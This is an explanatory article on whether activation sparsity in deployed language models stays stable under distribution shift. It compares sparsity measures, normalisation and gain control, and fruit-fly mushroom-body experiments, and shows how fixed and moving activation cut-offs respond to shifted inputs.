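# Whether activation sparsity in deployed language models stays stable under distribution shift

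## What activation sparsity is and how it is measured

Activation sparsity means that only a few of a neural network's internal units respond to any one input, while the rest output zero or close to zero. In a language model, the input at each step is a token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer has thousands of units that could respond to it. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 units in each feed-forward layer, an average token activates 911 of them, about 16%. Adding a mild penalty on activity to the training objective reduced the average to below 30.

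Figures like these are averages over a sample of text, usually close to the training data. But users send a deployed model legal contracts, Finnish text, olympiad problems or a whole code repository. Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those used to train it or tune its settings. Whether sparsity stays stable under such a shift depends a good deal on which quantity one measures.

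### Where activations sit in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps one vector of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which both add their output to the vector. Sparsity can mean something different in each of these places.

The hidden state is the vector passed from one block to the next. The last hidden state is the one at the final layer and the final input token, and the model predicts the next token from it. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that its entries are rarely exactly zero. A sparse hidden state is therefore one in which a few entries are much larger than the others.

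Attention moves information from earlier tokens into the current one. The model computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. Attention is sparse when a few earlier tokens receive nearly all the weight. The number of these weights grows with the length of the text, whereas the number of units in a feed-forward layer is fixed.

The feed-forward layer handles each token separately, and most work on activation sparsity concerns it. In current models it usually has a gated form. For an input vector $x$,

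$$u = W_u x, \qquad g = \sigma(W_g x), \qquad z = u \odot g, \qquad y = W_d z,$$

where the $W$s are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The numbers in $W_g x$, before $\sigma$ acts on them, are the pre-activations. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, call $x$ the input vector, $u$ the up-projection, $g$ the gate and $z$ the intermediate vector. They found that models tolerate forced zeros best in the intermediate vector, so "this model is 50% sparse" means little until one knows which vector the speaker has in mind.

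The choice of $\sigma$ matters even more. ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to exactly zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most recent models use SiLU or GELU, smooth functions that turn negative inputs into small but nonzero outputs, so anyone measuring sparsity in those models has to choose a threshold below which an activation is small enough to ignore.

### Why anyone wants sparsity

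If the gate of unit $j$ is zero, then $z_j$ is zero whatever $u_j$ is, and the computer can skip both the row of $W_u$ that produces $u_j$ and the column of $W_d$ that multiplies $z_j$. The potential saving is large, because feed-forward layers hold over two-thirds of the parameters and account for over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models, according to figures that Cetin and colleagues cite. But computing the gates still takes about a third of the layer's computation, and graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers, so official routines for sparse matrices often run slower than the dense ones. With purpose-built routines, Cetin and colleagues made the forward pass 17.0% faster at 0.5 billion parameters and 20.5% faster at 2 billion. These gains are far smaller than the unit counts alone would suggest, since an average token in these models activates fewer than 40 units per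 layer.

Sparsity also makes a model easier to interpret. A researcher can inspect thirty active units one by one and look up which texts activate each of them, which would be impractical with five thousand. The number of active units also carries some information. In the sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model, the common tokens with the fewest active units were fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nlm", after which the next token is easy to guess. The tokens with the most active units included "Vermont" and "formaldehyde".

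Both uses depend on some stability. Methods for SiLU and GELU models often choose a cut-off using a calibration set, a sample of text fixed before deployment, and zero the activations below it. If activations are larger on new text than on the sample, the cut-off removes fewer of them and the speed gain shrinks. If they are smaller, it removes more than intended and the answers may get worse. Szatkowski and colleagues list overfitting to the calibration data among the known risks of such methods.

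### The measures

Take a vector $h$ with $d$ entries. The simplest measure is the active fraction, the share of entries whose size exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$A_\varepsilon(h) = \frac{\#\{i : |h_i| > \varepsilon\}}{d}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the measure counts the non-zero entries, and multiplying the vector by a positive constant doesn't change the count. With a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, the count depends on scale. For example, the vector (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) has one entry above 1.5, but doubling the vector raises that to five. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) criticizes both versions. An exact count treats an infinitesimal value the same as a huge one, which makes it useless in the presence of noise, and a thresholded count depends heavily on the value of $\varepsilon$. These objections matter little for ReLU layers, where the zeros are exact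 and are what the hardware skips, but they apply fully to SiLU and GELU layers.

One solution is to set the threshold relative to the vector. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the vector's total, and count the rest as zeros. With $p = 0.5$, this rule keeps one entry of (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) and three of (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0), and rescaling either vector doesn't change the number kept.

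The remaining measures capture concentration, that is, how unevenly a vector spreads its magnitude over its entries, whether or not any entry is zero. Top-k Energy is the share of the energy (the sum of squares) in the largest $k$ per cent of the entries. If $\mathcal{T}_k$ denotes the positions of those entries,

$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

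Multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't change this measure, because the constant appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Jin and colleagues use it as their main measure when they report that last hidden states become more concentrated on harder inputs. For comparison, a long vector of random draws from a normal distribution, which is not considered sparse, already has about 44% of its energy in its top 10% of entries.

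Hoyer sparsity compares two ways of measuring a vector's length, the sum of absolute values $\|h\|_1 = \sum_i |h_i|$ and the Euclidean length $\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$:

$$\text{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1 / \|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, chose this form so that a vector with a single non-zero entry scores 1 and a vector whose entries all have the same size scores 0. Scaling the vector changes both lengths by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. *DeepHoyer* (2019) gives the same reason why a training penalty built on that ratio is scale-invariant.

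Treves-Rolls sparseness comes from neuroscience. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* presents it as an extension of "the proportion of neurons that are firing" to neurons with graded firing rates $r_i$:

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i / d\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 / d}.$$

A lower $a$ means sparser activity. It ranges from $1/d$, when only one neuron fires, to 1, when all neurons fire at the same rate, and doubling every rate does not change it. If all active neurons fire at the same rate, $a$ equals the fraction that are active. Some papers, including *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, use the rescaled form $(1-a)/(1-1/d)$, which is close to 1 for sparse codes.

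Firing rates are never negative, but activations can be, so the formula needs absolute values when applied to them. It then becomes $a = (\|h\|_1/\|h\|_2)^2/d$, which uses the same ratio as Hoyer sparsity. The two measures therefore always agree on which of two vectors with the same number of entries is sparser, so reporting both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

The Gini index is the economists' measure of unequal incomes, applied to activation strengths. It compares every entry with every other and sets the sum of the differences in size against the vector's total. With $m_i = |h_i|$ for the size of entry $i$,

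$$\text{Gini}(h) = \frac{1}{2d\,\|h\|_1} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} |m_i - m_j|.$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same size and approaches 1 when one entry holds the whole total, and it too is unaffected by scale. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six desirable properties, and only the Gini index had all six. Hoyer sparsity lacked one because its value changes when a vector is joined to a copy of itself. For (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0), it falls from 0.57 to 0.49, although the proportions of large and small values stay the same. Hoyer values from layers of different widths may therefore not be directly comparable.

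Effective rank treats the energies as probabilities and asks how many entries share them. With $p_i = h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2$,

$$\text{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

A lower effective rank means a sparser vector, and the measure is again unaffected by scale. Szatkowski and colleagues use the term in the older sense of Roy and Vetterli, which applies the same entropy idea to the singular values of a matrix holding the activations for many tokens. That version measures how many directions the whole collection uses. If each of a thousand tokens activates only one unit, and a different unit each time, the effective rank of each vector is as low as possible, while that of the matrix is as high as possible.

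Some statistics that papers offer as signs of sparsity depend on scale. Jin and colleagues also report the mean absolute value of the hidden state, which halves if the whole vector halves. They use it only for comparisons within one model and layer, where the lengths of the vectors are broadly similar. How much scale can vary depends on normalisation, which rescales a vector by a statistic of its own entries.

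### Two vectors with the same zeros

The vectors (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) and (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0) both have three zeros among eight entries, or 37.5%. The first has an energy of 16 + 4 = 20, and its largest entry accounts for 16 of that, or 80%. The second has an energy of 45, and each nonzero entry accounts for 9, or 20%. The ratio $\|h\|_1/\|h\|_2$ is $8/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.79$ for the first and $15/\sqrt{45} \approx 2.24$ for the second, which gives Hoyer values of about 0.57 and 0.32.

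| Measure | (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) | (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0) | Sparser means | Changes when the vector is multiplied by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active fraction, threshold 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | lower | no |
| Active fraction, threshold 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | lower | yes |
| Top-k Energy, largest entry only | 0.800 | 0.200 | higher | no |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.569 | 0.324 | higher | no |
| Treves-Rolls sparseness | 0.400 | 0.625 | lower | no |
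| Gini index | 0.563 | 0.375 | higher | no |
| Effective rank | 0.272 | 0.625 | lower | no |

Suppose a layer responds to familiar text with the second vector and to unfamiliar text with the first. An engineer who skips zeros would correctly call its sparsity stable, since the saving is the same, while a researcher who tracks concentration would correctly report a large rise.

The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) distinguish activity sparseness, the share of inactive units, from population sparseness, a concentration measure. They note that when a few units respond strongly and many others respond weakly, population sparseness is near its maximum while activity sparseness is low. For example, the vector (100,1,1,1,1,1,1,1) has no zeros, but its first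 entry holds 99.9% of the energy. Such a coordinate is called a massive activation when it occurs in a language model, and it can almost entirely determine an energy-based measure.

### Three senses of "stable"

Even for a fixed measure, "sparsity stays the same" can mean that the average share of active units, the spread of that share across tokens, or the set of active units does not change.

Most papers report average sparsity, but sparsity often varies widely around that average. *Prox* (2026), which describes a method that skips feed-forward computation below a calibrated threshold, measured sparsity token by token. Within a single layer, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was about 17 percentage points, and it was still about 12 after averaging over all layers. A rule that keeps a fixed number of entries gives every token the same sparsity, but on Qwen3-8B the threshold beat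 this rule by 1.0 to 3.0 points at equal average sparsity, presumably because some tokens need more computation than others. The variation does make methods harder to compare. *ActTail* (2026) left the threshold version of a rival method, TEAL, out of its tests because that version reaches different sparsity levels on different inputs.

The number of active units can vary even more across tokens in models that produce zeros themselves. In the sparse model of Cetin and colleagues, the token with the most active units in a layer often has over ten times the mean number. Under their heaviest sparsity penalty, tokens averaged less than one active unit per layer, but a small fraction still activated several hundred.

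Two inputs can activate the same number of units without activating the same ones. A layer of 1,000 units might respond to English with one set of 100 and to Japanese with a different set of 100. The active fraction is 10% in both cases, and its spread across tokens is also the same if every token activates exactly 100 units, but units that a researcher had labelled "English" would be inactive on Japanese text. A simple way to detect this is to measure overlap, which is the number of units active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one.

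Neuroscientists draw the same distinction by applying one formula either across units for a single stimulus (population sparseness) or across stimuli for a single unit (lifetime sparseness). A unit that responds to only a few stimuli has high lifetime sparseness. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes. A stable count of active units is therefore weak evidence that individual units keep their roles.

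### Kinds of shift

A new domain or language changes the tokens themselves, as when a threshold chosen on English encyclopaedia articles is applied to Python or Finnish. It matters whether the text is new to the model or only missing from the calibration set. A model may have trained on a great deal of Python while the calibration set contained none, in which case Python is a shift only from the data used to set the frozen threshold.

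Questions can be made harder without changing their topic or format. Jin and colleagues compare mathematics problems across graded levels of difficulty. They also add five or ten wrong options to multiple-choice questions that already have ten, and place statements in the prompt that contradict what the model learned in training. Adding options is a useful control because the wording of the question stays the same, although the prompt gets longer. It is arguable whether greater difficulty counts as a distribution shift, since a model's training data may contain many competition problems even if the model fails at them. Outsiders can seldom check, because developers rarely disclose that data.

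Jin and colleagues also count longer context, meaning more text before a given token, as a form of difficulty. Their inputs range from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Unlike the other forms of difficulty, longer context changes the computation directly, because each added token is another one the model can attend to, however easy the question.

A distribution shift can also change the average active fraction even when the model treats each token the same way. In data from Cetin and colleagues, the first few tokens of a sequence activate the most units, and the number then drops steeply. A batch of short chat messages will therefore have a higher average active fraction than a batch of long documents. Text full of web links should also produce sparser activations than text full of place names and chemicals. Ruling out these effects requires comparing tokens of the same kind at the same position.

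### What a batch average hides

*BitSparse* (2026) is an example of careful batch-level reporting. It gives each layer's mean share of zeros, each layer's lowest share in any batch, and the lowest batch value after averaging over layers, from 256 batches of one 4,096-token sequence each. Those minima reveal unusually dense sequences, but averaging over a sequence can hide unusually dense tokens. If 41 tokens in a sequence (1%) go from 5% active units to 50%, the sequence average rises by less than half a point, to about 5.5%. If some tokens become denser while others become sparser, the average may not change at all.

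Whether the average number of active units is a sufficient measure depends on the use. For speed it often is. Cetin and colleagues found that a layer's mean count of active units predicts its speed-up almost perfectly (a correlation beyond −0.99), while the maximum had a visible effect in only one layer. However, they had designed their routines to hide the delay from tokens with many active units. For memory, a single token can cause a problem, because a compact storage format that reserves room for a fixed number of non-zero values overflows on the first token that exceeds it. In training, they had to send such tokens to a separate dense store. A single token can also harm output quality if a threshold removes most of the response to a number that the answer depends on.

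Jin and colleagues say that the link between difficulty and concentration is noisy for individual examples and becomes clear only over a whole dataset. A monitor that tried to flag a single hard or unfamiliar prompt by its sparsity could not average out that noise.

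## What normalisation and gain control hold constant

Gain control is any mechanism that adjusts the strength of responses to keep overall activity within a range. Neuroscientists described it in the eye and the visual cortex well before engineers put normalisation layers into neural networks, and the formulas are closely related. For example, light intensity varies by a factor of about ten billion between an overcast night and a sunny day. Photoreceptors shift their sensitivity to match the background light, so two images that differ only in brightness produce responses of similar strength. Whether the share of active neurons also stays steady depends on which neurons have their responses divided by the same value and on whether a threshold is applied afterwards.

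### Dividing by a common pool

The standard model of this process, divisive normalisation, dates from the early 1990s and first served to explain responses in the primary visual cortex. It divides each neuron's response by a constant plus the summed activity of a pool of neurons. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives a common form, which in slightly different notation is

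$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\rho^{\,n} + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}.$$

Here $D_j$ is the input that drives neuron $j$, $\gamma$ sets the overall responsiveness, and the exponent $n$ amplifies strong inputs relative to weak ones. The constant $\rho$ prevents division by zero and determines how strong the input must be before responses level off.

With $n = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, $\rho = 2$ and the drives (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) from the previous section, the pool sums to 8, so the divisor is 10 and the responses are (0.4,0.1,0.1,0.1,0.1,0,0,0). Doubling every drive raises the divisor to 18 and the responses to about (0.44,0.11,0.11,0.11,0.11,0,0,0), an increase of only 11%. In both cases the first neuron responds four times as strongly as each of the next four, and the last three are silent.

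When all neurons share one divisor, the division multiplies the whole vector by a single positive number. For any input, this leaves the number of non-zero entries and every scale-invariant measure of sparsity unchanged. A common normalisation pool can therefore keep total activity nearly constant over a huge range of input strengths without making the response sparser or denser.

The exponent does change sparseness. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* gives about 2 as the typical exponent in the primary visual cortex. With $n = 2$, the numerators become (16,1,1,1,1,0,0,0), and the largest entry's share of the energy rises from 80% to 98.5%. Hoyer sparsity rises from 0.57 to 0.87, although five of the eight neurons are still active. Squaring the drives without dividing them would raise sparseness by the same amount. Squaring doesn't change the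 sparseness of (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0), because its active entries stay equal.

Local pools can increase or decrease sparseness, because different neurons then have different divisors. Suppose two neurons have drives of 4 and 1, with $n = 1$ and $\rho = 1$. If each neuron's pool contains only the other neuron, the responses are 4/2 = 2 and 1/5 = 0.2, and the ratio between them grows from 4:1 to 10:1. If each neuron's pool contains only itself, the responses are 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5, and the ratio shrinks to 1.6:1.

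A threshold applied after the division also changes sparseness, but the common divisor keeps the number of responses above it stable when the input's strength changes. Without normalisation, doubling the vector (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) raised the number of entries above 1.5 from one to five. After division by the common pool, one response exceeds a threshold of 0.15 both before and after the doubling. The count still changes with the input's shape. The vector (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0) gives five responses of about 0.18, all above the threshold.

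Image networks provide some evidence on local pools. In *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, Miller, Chung and Miller arranged the features in each layer along a line and divided each one by the activity of its neighbours, with weights that decayed exponentially with distance. They did this after the ReLU in all five convolutional layers, in a network with no other normalisation and in networks with batch, group or layer normalisation. The divisive layers raised the Gini index of their own activity, whereas the other three kinds of normalisation lowered it. The rise is compatible with the argument about common pools, because neighbouring features had different divisors.

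The fall under the other methods probably has to do with subtracting a mean, which all three do before dividing. The vector (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0) has a mean of 1.875. Subtracting it turns the 3s into 1.125 and the zeros into −1.875, and the Gini index of the absolute values drops from 0.375 to 0.125.

The order was different in the final layer, however, which was least sparse with no normalisation, then increasingly sparse with divisive normalisation alone, the two kinds combined, and the conventional methods alone. The methods that made their own layers less sparse thus produced the sparsest final layer. Training adapts all the later weights to the normalisation in place, so a normaliser's effect on its own layer is a poor guide to sparsity in later layers.

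### The fruit fly with its gain control blocked

In the fruit fly, experimenters can switch gain control off and measure the effect on sparsity. Projection neurons carry odour signals to the mushroom body, a learning centre where about 2,000 Kenyon cells in each half of the brain store odour memories. Many projection neurons respond to most odours, but only about 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond to any given odour. Each half of the brain also has one large inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, which branches throughout the mushroom body.

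Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, showed that these cells form a feedback loop. Activating the Kenyon cells excited APL, and activating APL almost completely suppressed the Kenyon cells' odour responses. To break the loop, they gave APL a protein that blocks a neuron's output above about 30 °C. Their genetic method put the protein in neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons at random, so flies with the same genotype and raised in the same way could serve as controls.

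With APL blocked at 32 °C, the responses to a panel of seven odours became less sparse across the population and more correlated between odours.

The size of the effect depended on the odour. Isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate evoke about 2,030 and 1,860 spikes per second in total across 24 types of receptor neuron, while δ-decalactone evokes only 286. Divisive normalisation in the antennal lobe, the stage between the receptors and the mushroom body, removes most of this difference. Lin and colleagues estimated totals of 1,238, 1,310 and 937 respectively after that stage, so the largest gap shrinks from about sevenfold to 1.4-fold. Predicted sparseness still differed, at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.50.

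In flies with a working APL neuron, Kenyon cell sparseness differed only slightly between δ-decalactone and mixtures of the two fruity compounds. Blocking APL made this difference much larger, because the responses to the mixtures broadened and the response to δ-decalactone did not. APL feedback had kept sparseness nearly constant across inputs that would otherwise have produced quite different levels.

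To test whether this matters for behaviour, Lin and colleagues trained 694 flies in single-fly chambers. Each fly chose between two odours, received electric shocks with one of them, and chose again five minutes later. The experimenters dissected the brains only after these tests, to find out which APL neurons carried the blocking protein. At 32 °C but not at 21 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked were worse than controls at learning to distinguish 1:4 and 4:1 mixtures of the fruity compounds (P = 0.0012 for the interaction). When one of the odours was δ-decalactone, blocking APL made no detectable difference (P = 0.53).

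Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL might impair discrimination for reasons unrelated to sparse coding. Ruling that out would require activating chosen groups of Kenyon cells directly, which was not possible with the techniques of the time. But learning with dissimilar odours was normal, which is evidence against a general learning defect.

An APL neuron that inhibits every Kenyon cell sounds like a common pool, which by the argument above shouldn't affect sparseness at all. It does so because Kenyon cells have firing thresholds. Bergmann, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit*, model the response of cell $j$ as

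$$y_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(E_j - \alpha \sum_k E_k - C\,\theta_j\Big),$$

where $E_j$ is the excitation that the cell receives from projection neurons, $\alpha$ is the strength of inhibition, and $C\,\theta_j$ is the cell's threshold. Subtracting the same amount of inhibition from every cell pushes the weakly excited ones below zero, where the ReLU silences them. Bergmann and colleagues tuned the model so that 10% of cells respond on average and 20% do so without inhibition. They took these targets from the 2014 experiments, so the doubling is an assumption of the model and not a new measurement. The control in this model is also imperfect: doubling every input doubles both the excitation and the inhibition but not the threshold, so a stronger odour of the same composition can still activate more cells.

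Weakening the feedback had much less effect than blocking it. When Lin and colleagues reduced APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter, Kenyon cell sparseness did not change. They suggest that any loss of inhibition lets the Kenyon cells drive APL harder, which makes up for part of the loss.

Later studies examined where APL acts. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) studied it in the calyx, where Kenyon cells receive their input, in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more strongly than distant ones, so one neuron can work like several inhibitory neurons. The pool is therefore partly local, which gives the circuit a second way to alter sparseness.

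The sparsest possible response would not be the best one. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* points out that if each odour had only one Kenyon cell to represent it, the fly could encode only about 2,000 odours and would miss one whenever its cell failed to respond. Some overlap between responses also helps the fly recognise a slightly different mixture as the same smell.

### Fast gain control and slow plasticity

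Divisive normalisation acts within a single response. Neurons also adjust their gain to recent stimuli, quickly and reversibly, without changing the connections between them. *Adaptive Coding Efficiency in Recurrent Cortical Circuits via Gain Control* (Duong, Bredenberg and colleagues, 2023) models 255 neurons tuned to the orientation of lines, with adjustable gains and fixed connections. The gains minimise a weighted sum of three terms: the error in reconstructing the stimulus, the total activity, and the distance of the gains from their original values.

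The test used a small distribution shift in which every orientation at first appeared equally often, and then one became much more frequent. In recordings from cat visual cortex, neurons adapt to such a change so that their average responses stay nearly equal. The model reproduced this by changing only its gains. Without adaptation, the averages became substantially unequal. Adjusting gains also requires setting only 255 numbers, compared with about 65,000 for a full matrix of connections.

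Only each neuron's average response over many stimuli stays constant in this case, so the number of neurons that respond to any one stimulus can still change. Separate gains also change the ratios between neurons' responses, which division by a common pool preserves.

Homeostatic plasticity is slower. Over hours or days, neurons change the strength of their connections or the number of their ion channels to bring activity back towards a set level. Bergmann and colleagues tested this by giving Kenyon cells a heat-activated channel and keeping the flies at 31 °C for 24 hours, which made the cells overactive throughout. Afterwards the Kenyon cells had fewer of the sodium channels that neurons need to fire, as expected if they were compensating. But APL had also become less sensitive to Kenyon cell activity, so it inhibited them less.

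The two adaptations worked against each other. Kenyon cell responses to odours did not fall consistently, and in one part of the mushroom body they rose. When the experimenters blocked APL, the previously overactive cells responded far more weakly than those of control flies, which revealed the underlying loss of excitation. The experimenters measured the size of responses, not the number of responding cells, but the results show that a circuit with several homeostatic mechanisms can still fail to return to its earlier level of activity.

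Slow compensation can also even out differences between cells. *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance* (Abdelrahman, Vasilaki and Lin, 2021) describes a model in which realistic variation among Kenyon cells made the simulated fly worse at learning the values of several odours. Performance recovered when the variations offset one another so that all cells were equally active on average. The anatomy of real Kenyon cells shows similar offsets.

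### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Language models have a close relative of the fast mechanism. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) takes a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2, \qquad \text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + c}} + b_i.$$

The gains $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are learned in training, one of each per coordinate, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) leaves out the mean and the offsets:

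$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + c}}.$$

*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) shows that LayerNorm, BatchNorm and divisive normalisation are versions of one formula with different pools. LayerNorm pools over all the units in a layer for one input, BatchNorm over many inputs, and divisive normalisation over a unit's neighbours. RMSNorm also fits this formula, as divisive normalisation with the whole vector as its pool. To encourage sparse activity, Ren and colleagues added a separate penalty on the pre-normalisation activations.

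Multiplying $x$ by ten makes its mean, standard deviation and root mean square ten times larger, so normalisation cancels the factor, apart from the negligible effect of $c$. Before applying its learned gains, RMSNorm also preserves the ratios between entries. It turns (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) into about (2.53,0.63,0.63,0.63,0.63,0,0,0), and (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0) into five entries of about 1.26 and three zeros. Both results have a total energy of 8, but the largest entry still holds 80% of it in the first and 20% in the second.

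The learned gains can make even the overall scale vary with the input. If the first coordinate has a gain of 2 and the others have a gain of 1, the two normalised vectors have energies of 27.2 and 12.8 after the gains are applied. The first vector's energy is higher because most of it was in the amplified coordinate.

Normalisation also does not fix the distribution of the values in the next layer. The pre-activation of unit $j$ is the product of its weight vector $w_j$ with the normalised input $\hat{x}$:

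$$a_j = w_j \cdot \hat{x} = \|w_j\|\,\|\hat{x}\|\cos\theta_j.$$

RMSNorm sets the length $\|\hat{x}\|$ to $\sqrt{d}$ before it applies the learned gains, and the weight norm $\|w_j\|$ does not change after training. The angle $\theta_j$ between the input and the weights can still vary, and it determines whether the pre-activation is large, small or negative.

The same point holds for the layer as a whole. If $\bar{w}$ is the average of the weight vectors and $C_w$ is their covariance matrix, then across the units of the layer

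$$\text{mean}(a) = \bar{w}\cdot\hat{x}, \qquad \text{variance}(a) = \hat{x}^{\top} C_w\,\hat{x}.$$

Both depend on the direction of $\hat{x}$. The variance is the same for all inputs of a given length only if the weights vary equally in every direction. A layer with fresh random weights nearly meets this condition, but training generally makes the weights vary more in some directions than in others. For example, suppose a layer takes inputs with two coordinates, and its weights have a standard deviation across units of 1 on the first coordinate and 1.3 on the second. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) have the same length, but their pre-activations have standard deviations of 1 and 1.3 respectively.

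Normalising after the weights would remove this problem. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) did this for image networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. They applied LayerNorm to the pre-activations, so these had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image. Transformers normally apply LayerNorm to the vector that enters the feed-forward layer, before multiplying it by the weights.

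Eyono and colleagues trained and tested their networks on pictures of clothing with randomly altered brightness. LayerNorm improved accuracy, most of all when brightness varied widely. They then replaced LayerNorm with inhibitory units that learned to hold the mean and variance of activity near the same targets. The units did this, but accuracy remained lower than with LayerNorm. Accuracy matched LayerNorm's only when the researchers also normalised the error signals that update the weights during training, and centring those signals on zero was enough by itself.

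LayerNorm's success with varied inputs is therefore weak evidence that it helps by keeping activations steady. The experiment also did not test distribution shift in the usual sense, because training and testing used the same range of brightness.

### A fixed cut-off on a changing distribution

A small change in the spread of pre-activations can have a large effect on sparsity. Suppose that the pre-activations in a layer follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that a unit counts as active when its value exceeds a cut-off $t$. The active fraction is then

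$$A = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off of 1.645 leaves 5% of units active. If the standard deviation rises to 1.3, the same cut-off is only 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and about 10% of units exceed it.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Active with a cut-off fixed at 1.645 | Active with a cut-off at $m + 1.645\,s$ |
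|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 1.3 | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The relative error grows as the target becomes sparser. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.3, a layer with 25% of its units active goes to 30%, while a layer with 1% active goes to 3.7%. The active units in a very sparse layer are in the far tail of the distribution, where their share changes fastest in relative terms.

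A cut-off that moves with the mean and standard deviation of each token's pre-activations keeps 5% active in every row of the table. Gemma 3n, an open-weight model from Google, uses a rule of this kind. The share stays at 5% only if the distribution keeps its shape. If the pre-activations were uniformly rather than normally distributed, a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above the mean would leave only 2.5% active.

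Outliers cause a more serious failure. If one of 1,000 units with normally distributed pre-activations is set to 100, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.3 and the moving cut-off rises to about 5.6. The outlier is then almost certainly the only active unit, so the active fraction drops from 5% to 0.1%. A cut-off fixed at 1.645 would be more stable in this case, keeping about 50 units active.

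A ReLU unit is active when its pre-activation is above zero. If the layer has no offsets, multiplying its input by a positive number changes no signs, so the same units stay active. The active fraction then depends on the mean of the pre-activations relative to their standard deviation. If they are normally distributed with a mean of −1.645 and a standard deviation of 1, 5% of units are active, and if only the standard deviation rises to 1.3, about 10% are. Normalising the scale of the input doesn't prevent this, because the direction of the input affects both the mean and the standard deviation.

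### Which quantities change during use

After deployment, a model normally recomputes a few statistics for each token and leaves everything else as training or calibration set it.

| Quantity | Source | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance in LayerNorm, root mean square in RMSNorm | the current token's vector | recomputed for every token |
| Mean and variance in BatchNorm | the training dataset | frozen |
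| Gains $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ | training | frozen |
| Weight matrices | training | frozen |
| Cut-off chosen on a calibration set | the calibration text | frozen |
| Cut-off at the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | the current token's pre-activations | recomputed, with a frozen multiple |

During training, BatchNorm uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, but at inference, as Ren and colleagues describe, it uses those of the full dataset, which stay fixed. If a unit had a standard deviation of 1 on that dataset and has 1.3 on new inputs, BatchNorm passes the extra spread on unchanged, and a cut-off of 1.645 leaves about 10% of the unit's values active instead of 5%. LayerNorm and RMSNorm avoid this error in their own output, apart from the effect of the learned gains, but the weights that follow can reintroduce it.

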